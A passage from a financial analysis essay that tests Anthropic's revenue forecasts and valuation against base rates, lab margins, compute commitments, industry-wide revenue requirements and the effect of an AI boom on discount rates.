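Anthropic's forecast for 2028 and Morningstar's main forecast for 2031 are both below the steeper line, so both could be met even if revenue grew more slowly than it did in the third quarter. Only the forecast for 2036 requires faster growth than a straight line, and only slightly. Even if exponential growth always ends, as sceptics say, all three forecasts could still be right.

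But sustaining a straight line this steep for ten years would be extraordinary. Michael Mauboussin, an investment researcher, recommends checking any forecast against base rates, meaning how often similar companies have achieved the forecast result. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) groups companies since 1950 by sales and records how fast each group grew, after inflation, over periods of up to ten years. Larger companies grew more slowly on average, and their growth rates varied less. Fast growth in one period only weakly predicted growth in the next.

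Amazon is one of the best examples of growth from about this size. Its revenue rose from $74 billion in 2013 to $575 billion in 2023, which is 23% a year, or an average increase of $50 billion a year. The same growth rate would take Anthropic to about $625 billion in 2036. Apple's revenue started at $65 billion in 2010 and grew by 15% a year for ten years, a rate that would take Anthropic to about $340 billion. With inflation at 2%, Damodaran's main case requires about 26% a year in real terms. No company has yet had annual revenue of $1 trillion.

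These base rates apply only partly. Most companies in the record took decades to reach $80 billion in revenue, and by then their markets were mature. Anthropic got there from $1 billion in less than two years, so it may be at an earlier stage than its size suggests. Nvidia's revenue grew from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, which shows that very fast growth is possible at this scale. But that rise came from the same AI boom, so it is hardly independent evidence, and sustaining good growth for ten years is much rarer than growing exceptionally fast for two.

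The base rates are a better guide to the later years of the forecast than to the next two. On the steeper line, Anthropic's revenue doubles in the first year but grows by only about 10% in the tenth, a rate that very large companies have often achieved. It would still be hard to increase annual sales by another $86 billion every year when customers can switch labs in a month. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, then hardly grew for two months.

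## How much of the value of AI work the labs keep as profit

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A lab can meet its revenue forecasts and still disappoint its shareholders, because customers, software companies, cloud providers, chipmakers and employees all take a share of the value first.

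### Where $100 of work goes

Suppose an insurer used to pay people $100 to handle a claim. It now pays a software company $30 for the same work, and the software company pays Anthropic $20 to use Claude. The insurer saves $70 and the software company keeps $10.

These amounts are invented, but Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show roughly where its $20 would go. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The whole computing and infrastructure bill was $8.9 billion on Sacra's figures, so about $6.5 billion of computing went on other things, mainly the development of new models. (Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion. That is more than the whole computing bill, so it is probably the entire research budget, including staff.)

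| Who gets the $100 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurer, as a saving | $70.00 |
| Software company | $10.00 |
| Computing to serve the customer | $2.95 |
| Computing for research and other uses | $8.04 |
| Anthropic's staff, marketing and other costs | $7.02 |
| Stock-based pay and donations | $2.84 |
| Anthropic's operating profit | −$0.85 |

A mature lab should keep more of its revenue as profit. At the 27.5% operating margin in Damodaran's valuation, Anthropic would earn an operating profit of $5.50 on its $20 of revenue, or $4.13 after tax at 25%. If it reinvested a fifth of the after-tax profit, $3.30 would be left as free cash flow. So even in this favourable case, the lab's owners would get about 3% of what the work used to cost.

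### The capture rate

This example assumes that Anthropic's capture rate is 20%, the same figure used to convert its revenue into displaced wages. A proper measurement would compare the cost of using AI for a task with the pay of the people who used to do it, and count the time people now spend checking the result. The evidence below falls well short of that.

List prices depend on the amount of text, not on what the work is worth, so the capture rate could vary a lot. An agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000 costs $4.50 with Sonnet 5.5, $9 with Opus 5.5 and $22.50 with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for the most demanding projects. If the agent replaces an hour of work that costs $50, the capture rate is 9%, 18% or 45%. If someone has to spend half an hour checking the result, the employer saves only $25 of labor, which doubles the lab's share of the saving. For some work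 the saving may disappear altogether. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) argues that a bank can still get a client presentation more cheaply from a person, because an AI's version needs such careful checking.

Makridis and Johnston studied the related question of how AI's gains are divided between workers and the businesses that use it. They compared industries within the same state that had different exposure to AI, using records from 2017 to 2024 that cover more than 95% of US employers. By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to AI produced about 10% more and had a 4.8% higher wage bill. Since wages make up about 60% of output, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output and businesses kept the rest.

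Those 71 cents went to AI's users, and the study doesn't show how much of that they paid to AI suppliers. The gains also began in 2021, when the labs had hardly any revenue, so if AI caused the gains, its suppliers were capturing very little of them. But the gains may have had another cause, such as the pandemic's effect on office work, in which case the study is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

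### Why prices tend to fall

Suppose two labs can handle the insurer's claim equally well, each spending $3 on computing and charging $20. Either can win the other's customers by charging $18, and the other can win them back at $16. Both have already spent the money for training, and any price above $3 recovers some of it, so they can keep cutting. The price can keep falling until neither lab earns enough to pay for its next model. Insurers compete too, so policyholders may end up with much of the original $70 saving.

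Anthropic's prices are far above its serving costs. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or 15% of revenue, which leaves the 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Sceptics were wrong to think Anthropic lost money on every answer. But a rival with similar costs could charge 85% less and still cover the cost of each sale. Now that the prospectus has made the margin public, Parekh expects OpenAI to use it in setting its own prices.

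Other estimates of the gross margin are much lower. PitchBook's figure of about 44% subtracts all computing, including research. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* gives 40% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on serving customers had risen from 38% to more than 70% as its run rate grew from $9 billion to $44 billion, according to Galileo Research (2026). By this narrower measure, which leaves out research, Anthropic has already passed the 70% that Rolfes thought a $2 trillion price required. Yet it made an operating loss over the same six months, and a high gross margin is worth little to shareholders if research spending uses it up.

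A lab with a better model can charge more than its rivals. If a rival's model mishandles 10% of claims, Claude mishandles 5%, and each mistake costs the insurer $200, Claude saves the insurer an average of $10 per claim, and Anthropic can charge up to $10 more per claim. The premium lasts until the rival catches up. Khan expects businesses to keep paying it, because for more than two decades they have preferred the best software to the cheapest.

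Switching costs are lower for AI models than for most business software. Many companies use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them after each release, according to Sacra. A customer would find it harder to leave if its staff used Anthropic's own applications, connected to the customer's files. Khan calls these switching costs "emerging", which seems right because the applications are so new.

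Trust may protect the American labs from competition by cheap Chinese models, at least among customers who worry about their data. But American providers such as Fireworks now run the Chinese model Kimi K3 on computers in the US and keep no customer data, which addresses part of that worry.

A shortage of computing power also keeps prices up, because a lab with no spare capacity can't serve the customers a price cut would bring. This lasts only until new data centers open. Meanwhile, the owners of the computers can charge the labs more, so much of the benefit may go to the owners.

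### Evidence on pricing power

The $600 million that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter is 3.4% of what the same usage would have brought in at the old prices. If that happened every quarter, prices would fall by about 13% a year, much more slowly than the technology's costs are falling.

Rivals have cut prices more sharply. In June, Google reduced its AI Plus subscription from $7.99 a month to $4.99 and doubled the included storage. It later temporarily halved the price of its Gemini 3.7 Flash model for developers, ION Analytics reports. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) found that some of the lowest prices were below the cost of serving customers and that borrowed money was covering the difference. Those prices can't last, but a subsidised rival can still take customers for as long as its lenders keep covering the losses.

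Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a more lasting limit on prices. Sacra notes that customers can adapt the Chinese ones to their own work and run them through independent providers. The coding tool Cursor has a model, Composer 2.5, built on one of them, so a company that sells AI coding no longer has to buy all its AI from a lab like Anthropic. In ION Analytics' most pessimistic scenario, which is not its main forecast, open-weight models push the price of AI almost to zero.

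Rules that kept Chinese models out of government work would help American labs charge more. Good American open models would have the opposite effect.

Large customers can bargain over price. Anthropic's top five customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%. In the third quarter their share was 21%, which is still about $2.9 billion a year each on average. A customer that size can demand a discount, and it can afford to build its own model.

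Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' spending with a year earlier, is about 900%. This is very strong evidence of demand but weaker evidence of pricing power. If customers who accounted for a tenth of last year's revenue had all left and the rest were spending ten times as much, retention would still be 900%. The measure will become more informative once usage stops growing so fast. According to Kahn, Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make revenue safer, but a seller with complete control over its prices wouldn't need to offer the discounts.

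### Anthropic's margins

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains why Anthropic's computing costs fell from more than 250% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The company had ordered much of its capacity in advance, and its revenue then grew faster than the cost of that capacity.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing, share of revenue | Operating margin | Adjusted operating margin |
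|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | 72% | −35% | About −12% |
| Second | $11.6bn | 48% | 8% | 19% |
| Third | $17.0bn | 58% | −3% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations. In the third quarter, the excluded items included a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity. Leaving out only that charge gives an operating margin of about 8.5%. This is probably the fairest of the three figures for the quarter because it still counts stock-based pay. That pay is a normal cost of the business, since employees who stopped receiving shares would want more cash.

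In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a profit for the quarter. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the forecast was more accurate than it looks from the reported loss.

In its filing, Anthropic also blames $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing, Rijo reports, but it doesn't say how much more this cost than long-term capacity. If long-term capacity would have cost a third less, using it instead would have saved $1.7 billion and raised Anthropic's margin by 10 points. Nolan reports that the company expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace the expensive capacity over time.

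OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so any comparison with Anthropic rests on press reports and leaks. AI After Hours puts OpenAI's training costs at $13 billion to $25 billion, depending on how they are counted, against $4.1 billion for Anthropic. Galileo Research cites leaked projections in which Anthropic becomes profitable in 2028 or 2029 and OpenAI has no positive free cash flow until after 2030. Anthropic's operating loss had already fallen to 4% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Investors can't check in the same detail whether OpenAI is also ahead of its projections until it lists.

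### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue. About $72.4 billion of that loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose investors lend a company $1 billion and can take 10 million shares instead of repayment. At $100 a share, their claim is worth $1 billion. If the shares rise to $300, the claim is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss even though it has paid nothing. The reported loss grows as the share price rises. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's notes had in effect already become shares.

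Parekh explains that another $8.8 billion of the loss came from revaluing agreements to sell such notes. That more than covers the roughly $8 billion loss Damodaran had left after removing the $72 billion. The operating loss was only $693 million. The revaluations continued in the third quarter, and by the end of September the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, including $94 billion of these charges, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

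Existing shareholders bear a cost, because the lenders get shares at an old, low price. But a fully diluted valuation should already include those shares, so an investor who also subtracted the loss from Anthropic's profits would count the cost twice.

Cash flow looked much healthier. Anthropic brought in $3.93 billion in cash from its business in the first half and spent only $482 million on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That figure is a poor guide to later years, when payments on most of the company's computing contracts will begin.

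### How much computing Anthropic has to pay for

Reports of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion. The figures come from different dates and include different contracts.

Rolfes's $518 billion came from an early draft of the prospectus. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October 26 version, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total between Kahn's two figures. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by June 30. Adding these to the $475 billion gives the total of roughly $800 billion that Parekh and Mowshowitz use.

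The most complete figure for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion, from the November 10 amendment. It includes short-term contracts, leases that haven't begun and deals signed after September. The commitments extend to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
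| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449bn | $30bn |

The bill therefore rises by about two thirds after the first year. Even this total may be too low, because Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which is not included in the filing's table of obligations (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

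Anthropic wouldn't have to pay all of this if demand collapsed. Sean reports that its firmest commitments are minimum payments to three cloud providers, which total $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver the capacity. The SpaceX contract, which costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, is easier to end because either side can cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

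Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value, or $441 billion. This is the best estimate of what Anthropic owes regardless of demand, although it doesn't cover every contract. If the same 70% applied to the full $900.9 billion, Anthropic could not cancel about $630 billion.

Some of the bills will also grow before Anthropic pays them. It can cover rent on leased chips with $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe almost $65 billion. Until then, its free cash flow would look better because the rent would not appear as a cash payment.

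### When revenue falls short

Suppose a lab expects revenue of $100 billion. It has committed to $60 billion of computing and has $25 billion of other costs, so it expects a profit of $15 billion. If revenue comes in 20% lower, at $80 billion, and costs stay the same, profit falls by $20 billion, or 133%, leaving the lab with a $5 billion loss.

If revenue falls short of the plan and costs stay the same, the percentage fall in profit is the percentage shortfall in revenue divided by the planned profit margin. The next table shows the effect of a 20% shortfall at different margins, with and without the lab reducing some of its costs in line with revenue.

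| Planned operating margin | Profit falls by, if no costs fall | If half of costs fall with revenue | If all costs fall with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 133% | 77% | 20% |
| 27.5% | 73% | 46% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 35% | 20% |

Anthropic could survive such a shortfall in the next year. Its committed spending would support revenue of about $120 billion at the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs. If other costs equal a third of that revenue, it would make a profit of about $9 billion. With 20% less revenue and the same costs, it would lose about $15 billion, a small part of the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit it had before the listing. A similar miss in 2029 would be more dangerous, because the commitments will be larger and Anthropic may have spent much of its cash.

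Fixed costs also magnify the rise in profit when demand is higher than expected, as they did in early 2026. That gain is limited because a lab that runs out of capacity has to turn customers away or rent expensive computers at short notice.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that buying too little capacity would send customers to competitors, but buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it, so the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. If that is accurate, revenue should fall below the plan only about one time in ten. But Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon minimums several months later, and outsiders can't see which revenue scenario it used for them.

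### Is training an investment?

A lab pays to train a model before selling it, much as a carmaker pays for a factory. Suppose every model earns twice its training cost in the following year, after subtracting the cost of serving customers, and is then obsolete. Suppose also that the lab triples its training budget each year until the fourth year, then holds it steady.

| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on the next model | Cash left |
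|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $2bn | $3bn | −$1bn |
| 3 | $6bn | $9bn | −$3bn |
| 4 | $18bn | $27bn | −$9bn |
| 5 | $54bn | $27bn | $27bn |

Every model earns back twice what it cost, yet the lab loses money every year until its budget stops growing. Optimists see these losses as investment. Khan describes a loop in which better models bring in sales that pay for the next models.

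But the lab still has to spend $27 billion on training in year five. If it stopped training, it would have $54 billion that year and nothing to sell the year after. Galileo Research reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both close to an operating profit if training costs are excluded, but a lab that stopped training would soon lose its customers.

Most of the spending on training a model is effectively a running cost, because the model loses its value so quickly. According to Armstrong, over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, which suggests a useful life far shorter than five years. If models did last that long, it would make sense for accountants to spread their cost over those years, as they do with a factory, and a growing lab's profits would look much better. Training isn't wholly a running cost, though, since much of what a lab learns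 carries over to later models.

Neither method changes the cash flows in a DCF. The valuation depends largely on whether research takes a smaller share of revenue as the lab grows. That share could fall if AI progress slowed and each model stayed competitive for longer. But slower progress would also give cheap open models time to catch up, and prices could fall along with training costs. A lab would gain most if it could keep its lead while spending a shrinking share of revenue on research, but its rivals have a strong incentive to prevent that.

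Forecasts of training costs have not been reliable. The leaked projections that Galileo Research cites showed Anthropic's training costs peaking at about $30 billion a year and OpenAI's reaching $121 billion in 2028. If serving customers still took 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, the company was already spending on other computing at a rate of about $29 billion a year, and its commitments rise steeply after that.

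Damodaran's 27.5% operating margin leaves about 24 cents of each dollar of revenue for research computing if serving customers takes 15 cents and staff and other costs take 33 cents, as they did in the third quarter without the donation charge. Anthropic spent about 40 cents of each dollar on research computing in the first half of 2026. If it still needs 40 cents in 2036, its operating margin will be about 12%. In the rebuilt version of Damodaran's valuation, with revenue still reaching $1 trillion, that margin would make the company worth about $620 billion instead of $1.48 trillion.

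## Whether the forecasts for all AI companies can hold together

In his main case for Anthropic, Damodaran forecasts revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036. Investors in OpenAI, SpaceX and Google have their own forecasts, and many of these depend on the same customers, so each forecast can be believable even if their combined revenue isn't.

Suppose customers will spend $1 trillion a year on a new product sold by five companies, and investors in each company expect it to win 30% of the market. Each forecast is reasonable on its own, but together the five valuations depend on $1.5 trillion of sales. The companies' expected revenues should add up to $1 trillion even if nobody knows which company will win. For example, if each has a one-in-five chance of taking the whole market, each has an expected revenue of $200 billion.

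### The big market delusion

Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, blame this kind of mistake on overconfidence. A big market attracts founders who are unusually sure they will succeed and venture capitalists who are unusually sure they can pick the winners. Investors often price young companies on users or revenue, so nobody has to write down the market share needed to justify a price. A few of the companies may be worth their price, but the group is overpriced. The error persists more easily because different people own different companies, so no single investor has to believe all the forecasts.

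In 2015 Damodaran used a reverse DCF to work out how much revenue each listed online advertising company would need in 2025 to justify its price, as he recalls in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (2019). Facebook needed $129 billion, and all the companies together needed $523 billion, not counting private companies such as Snapchat. Advertisers had spent $138 billion online in 2014, and Damodaran expected the market to reach only $466 billion by 2025 even if half of all advertising moved online.

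But the market grew faster than he assumed. In 2024 Google, Amazon and Facebook's owner Meta together sold about $480 billion of advertising. The test gave a false alarm about the group because its estimate of the market was too low, and the same could happen with AI.

Two other cases in the post fit the theory better. In October 2018 the ten largest listed cannabis companies were worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their revenue. Cannabis shares lost more than half their value within about a year. More than two thirds of the dozens of online retailers listed in March 2000 failed, although online shopping became as important as their investors had hoped. In *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*, Pringle (2026) reports that Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, draws the same lesson for AI. Investors were right about the internet's potential, but many still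 lost a lot of money.

### Adding up the share prices

In August 2026 Damodaran applied the test to AI. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he put the combined value of AI companies at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low. With an operating margin of 20%, the companies would need about $5 trillion of yearly revenue if investors had to wait ten years, and more than $8 trillion if investors had to wait fifteen.

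At a 10% discount rate, the ten-year figure implies that investors will then pay a moderate multiple of about 13 times profit. But the required revenue is about as large as the entire AI market Damodaran was willing to accept in June.

Prices have since risen. The next table assumes a 25% after-tax margin, a final multiple of 16 times profit and a 10% discount rate. Under these assumptions, a $1.5 trillion price requires $973 billion of revenue in ten years.

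| Company | Valuation | Revenue needed in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 4 | $2.2tn | $1.43tn |
| SpaceX, at its June listing | $1.77tn | $1.15tn |
| OpenAI, its target for a listing | $1.25tn | $0.81tn |
| Total | $5.22tn | $3.39tn |

The SpaceX figure includes revenue from rockets and satellites, so the AI total should be lower. But the table leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta, the Chinese labs and dozens of start-ups. If the AI market reaches $5 trillion to $6 trillion, these three companies could meet their targets and leave $1.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion for everyone else. If it reaches only $3 trillion, the three prices can't all be right on these assumptions, even if no other company sells anything.

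Adding up valuations can also count some value twice. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, a tenth of Anthropic's value would already be in Google's share price. An investor who wants the value of the whole industry has to subtract such stakes.

### What the data centers need

Other estimates start from infrastructure spending instead of share prices. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings estimate that since 2024 Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have together spent $1.2 trillion on AI and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. The six companies are expected to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion in AI revenue over ten years.

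Bernstein and Cummings took the spending as given and used a discounted cash flow model to calculate the revenue needed. The lower figure would let the companies break even after their cost of capital, and the higher one would give them the same return they earn on their existing businesses.

The required revenue is two to three times the spending because data centers cost money to run, investors want a return, and chips wear out or become obsolete. An owner who buys $100 of chips that last six years needs about $23 a year after running costs to earn 10% a year. If running costs take 40% of revenue, the chips have to bring in $38 a year, or $230 over their life. If customers arrive two years late, the owner has only four years to earn the same return and needs about $64 of revenue a year.

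In 1900 electricity supplied 5% of mechanical power in factories and other businesses, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%. If AI took as long to spread, chips bought at the start would be worthless long before the end. Cummings expects someone to make trillions of dollars of profit from AI eventually, but not soon enough to justify the current spending.

A similar analysis by Callum Williams of The Economist in July 2026 found that AI revenue was growing fast, but not fast enough. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that Williams later compared several such estimates. By 2030, companies would need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of added AI revenue a year, five to six times what they make now. This is higher than the yearly average of the ten-year total because revenue starts low and has to rise.

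Other estimates are lower. Bain, a consulting firm, said in September 2025 that the industry would need about $2 trillion of new revenue by 2030. JPMorgan put the requirement at about $650 billion a year for $5 trillion of infrastructure, according to The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*. That could be enough if the revenue continued for decades, but six years of it comes to $3.9 trillion, so equipment that lasted only six years would lose money even if it cost nothing to run. The right figure depends partly on how much of the spending goes to buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips.

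The spending figures are also forecasts. Goldman Sachs infers its baseline of $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year, from expected sales of Nvidia's chips. It says it does not forecast demand for AI, so its figures can't show that customers will pay for what is built. If revenue disappoints, companies could build less, which would reduce the amount they have to earn. Being able to cut back is valuable to the cloud companies, but cuts would hurt the chipmakers, whose share prices depend on the orders. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) puts AI investment at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railroads, electrification or telecom networks took in their time.

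### Counting the same dollar twice

A data center pays off if its owner collects enough for the use of its computers, while a lab's shares pay off only if the lab has money left after paying for those computers. One investment can therefore succeed while the other fails. If competition shrinks the labs' margins, they might still pay the cloud companies in full while their own shareholders lose money. If the cloud companies build too much, computing becomes cheap, and the labs may benefit while the cloud companies lose money.

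Adding together the revenue of labs, cloud companies and chipmakers exaggerates what customers pay. If customers pay a lab $100, the lab might spend $58 of it on computing, the same share of revenue as Anthropic in the third quarter, and the cloud company might spend $30 of that on chips. The three companies' revenue would then total $188.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Kept for other costs and profit |
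|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $100 | $58 | $42 |
| Cloud company | $58 | $30 | $28 |
| Chipmaker | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Total | $188 | $88 | $100 |

The three companies report $188 of revenue, but only $100 came from customers. Similarly, the $5 trillion that share prices require and the $3 trillion that data centers require can't be added to get a total of $8 trillion, because much of the $3 trillion would be paid out of the $5 trillion.

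The data center figure can still understate what customers would have to spend. If cloud companies got all of their $3 trillion by renting computers to labs, and labs spent 58% of their revenue on computing, customers would have to pay the labs about $5.2 trillion. Cloud companies also sell some AI products directly to customers, so the total would be between $3 trillion and $5.2 trillion.

Circular financing is a separate problem. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales without any new money from customers. Gee (2026), in *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?*, warns that adding up such deals overstates the new capital coming into the industry. Gee doesn't think the deals are improper, since Nvidia earns real cash from selling chips and can invest it as it likes. But they make the companies more dependent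 on each other. If cheap open models took the labs' customers, the cloud companies would lose both the rent the labs pay them and the value of their stakes in the labs.

Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo, argues in Fortune (2026) that the most profitable part of the AI business depends on the least profitable part continuing to grow or raise money. An investor who owns shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and labs is therefore less diversified than the number of companies suggests.

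### Shares of world output and wages

The next table compares the industry's yearly totals with world output of $120 trillion and Miessler's rough figure of $40 trillion for knowledge-work pay. Both are assumed to grow by 4% a year from 2026. The last column again uses a 20% capture rate and the assumption of no new demand.

| Requirement | Yearly revenue | Share of world output | Share of knowledge-work pay | Work displaced, share of that pay |
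|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2030 | $0.65tn | 0.5% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Bain, 2030 | $2tn | 1.4% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Williams's comparison, 2030 | $2.4–3.0tn | 1.7–2.1% | 5–6% | 26–32% |
| Bernstein and Cummings, ten-year average | $1.3–1.9tn | 0.9–1.2% | 2.6–3.7% | 13–19% |
| Damodaran, $5tn of company value, 2036 | $5tn | 2.8% | 8.4% | 42% |
| Damodaran, with a 15-year wait, 2041 | $8tn | 3.7% | 11% | 56% |

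Even the largest revenue requirement looks modest as a share of world output, but it looks much larger when compared with wages. On the same assumptions, $1 trillion of revenue for Anthropic in 2036 corresponds to 8% of the world's knowledge work, which an optimistic investor might accept. The industry's $5 trillion corresponds to 42%, and few people who accept the figure for Anthropic have considered the industry total.

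At a capture rate of 50%, the 42% falls to 17%, and new demand would lower it further. The labs' revenue could also come from work outside the $40 trillion. So the total is possible within ten years, but only if AI replaces human work very quickly or customers pay the labs a large part of what they save.

### How an AI boom could change the discount rate

If AI companies did earn $5 trillion a year, the whole economy would probably change, including the return investors require. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting such a change should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates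 too.

The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

Real interest rate = ρ + g / σ

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. A safe, inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in ten years is worth $82 today at 2% and less than $7 at 31%.

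Shares are more complicated because faster growth can also raise profits. For a company that grows as fast as the economy, the terminal value formula divides cash flow by the discount rate minus growth. Leaving out risk, that difference is 1% in both examples, so the higher discount rate cancels the higher growth. But if σ is 0.5, raising growth from 1% to 3% doubles the difference from 2% to 4% and halves the company's value. Chow and his coauthors cite an estimate of σ as low as 0.1, which would make share prices fall sharply on news of faster growth.

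AI labs could still gain, because their cash flows might grow much faster than the economy. But an analyst can't combine revenue from an AI-driven boom with a discount rate from an ordinary economy. In the rebuilt version of Damodaran's October valuation, raising the discount rate by one percentage point lowers Anthropic's value by 18%.

#### AI shares as insurance

There is also an argument for a lower discount rate. A worker who fears losing income to AI might buy AI shares because they would pay most if that happened, just as people buy fire insurance despite its poor average return. If enough investors think this way, they will accept a lower return on AI shares and pay a higher price for them.

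*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Because it is poorer, it values an extra dollar about three times as much as before. AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends rise only 1.2-fold. A 1% yearly chance of this event is enough to make the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly twice that of other shares.

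An AI system wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says in the preface that one proposition, which isn't about share prices, is wrong as stated. The larger doubts are about whether AI shares can insure people against losing their wages. That insurance fails if competition or taxes take away the labs' profits just when workers lose their income. Most shares also belong to wealthy people, who depend less on wages. The premium in the model exists largely because households can't buy the stakes held by founders and private investors, so that part of it should shrink as more labs go public.

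In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. The average share would then have a much higher discount rate despite the low interest rate, so safe rates and required returns on shares have to be considered separately. Only a share that paid off when its owner became poorer could avoid the higher discount rate.

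#### What rates have done

Andrews and Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields would have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth. The fall could mean that the releases made extreme outcomes seem less likely.

Interest rates rose in 2026, and by August real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade, according to *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in the ten-year US yield since late February came from the real rate rather than expected inflation. On December 2 the ten-year real yield was 2.91% and the nominal yield 5.07%, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield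 Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

AI may have contributed to higher bond yields even if no one expected explosive growth. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* blames heavy borrowing by technology companies, which compete with governments and other borrowers for savings. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields hardly moved, and Brooks argues that they should have fallen if AI borrowing had been keeping them high. This test is useful, but it covers only one week, and companies don't cancel their borrowing plans that quickly.

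The level of rates also doesn't show whether investors see a chance of very fast growth. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, investors would require a ten-year real yield of 2.9% if they expected consumption to grow by about 1.9% a year, which is quite ordinary. They would require the same yield if they saw a 9% chance of growth of 30% a year throughout the decade and otherwise expected 1% a year.

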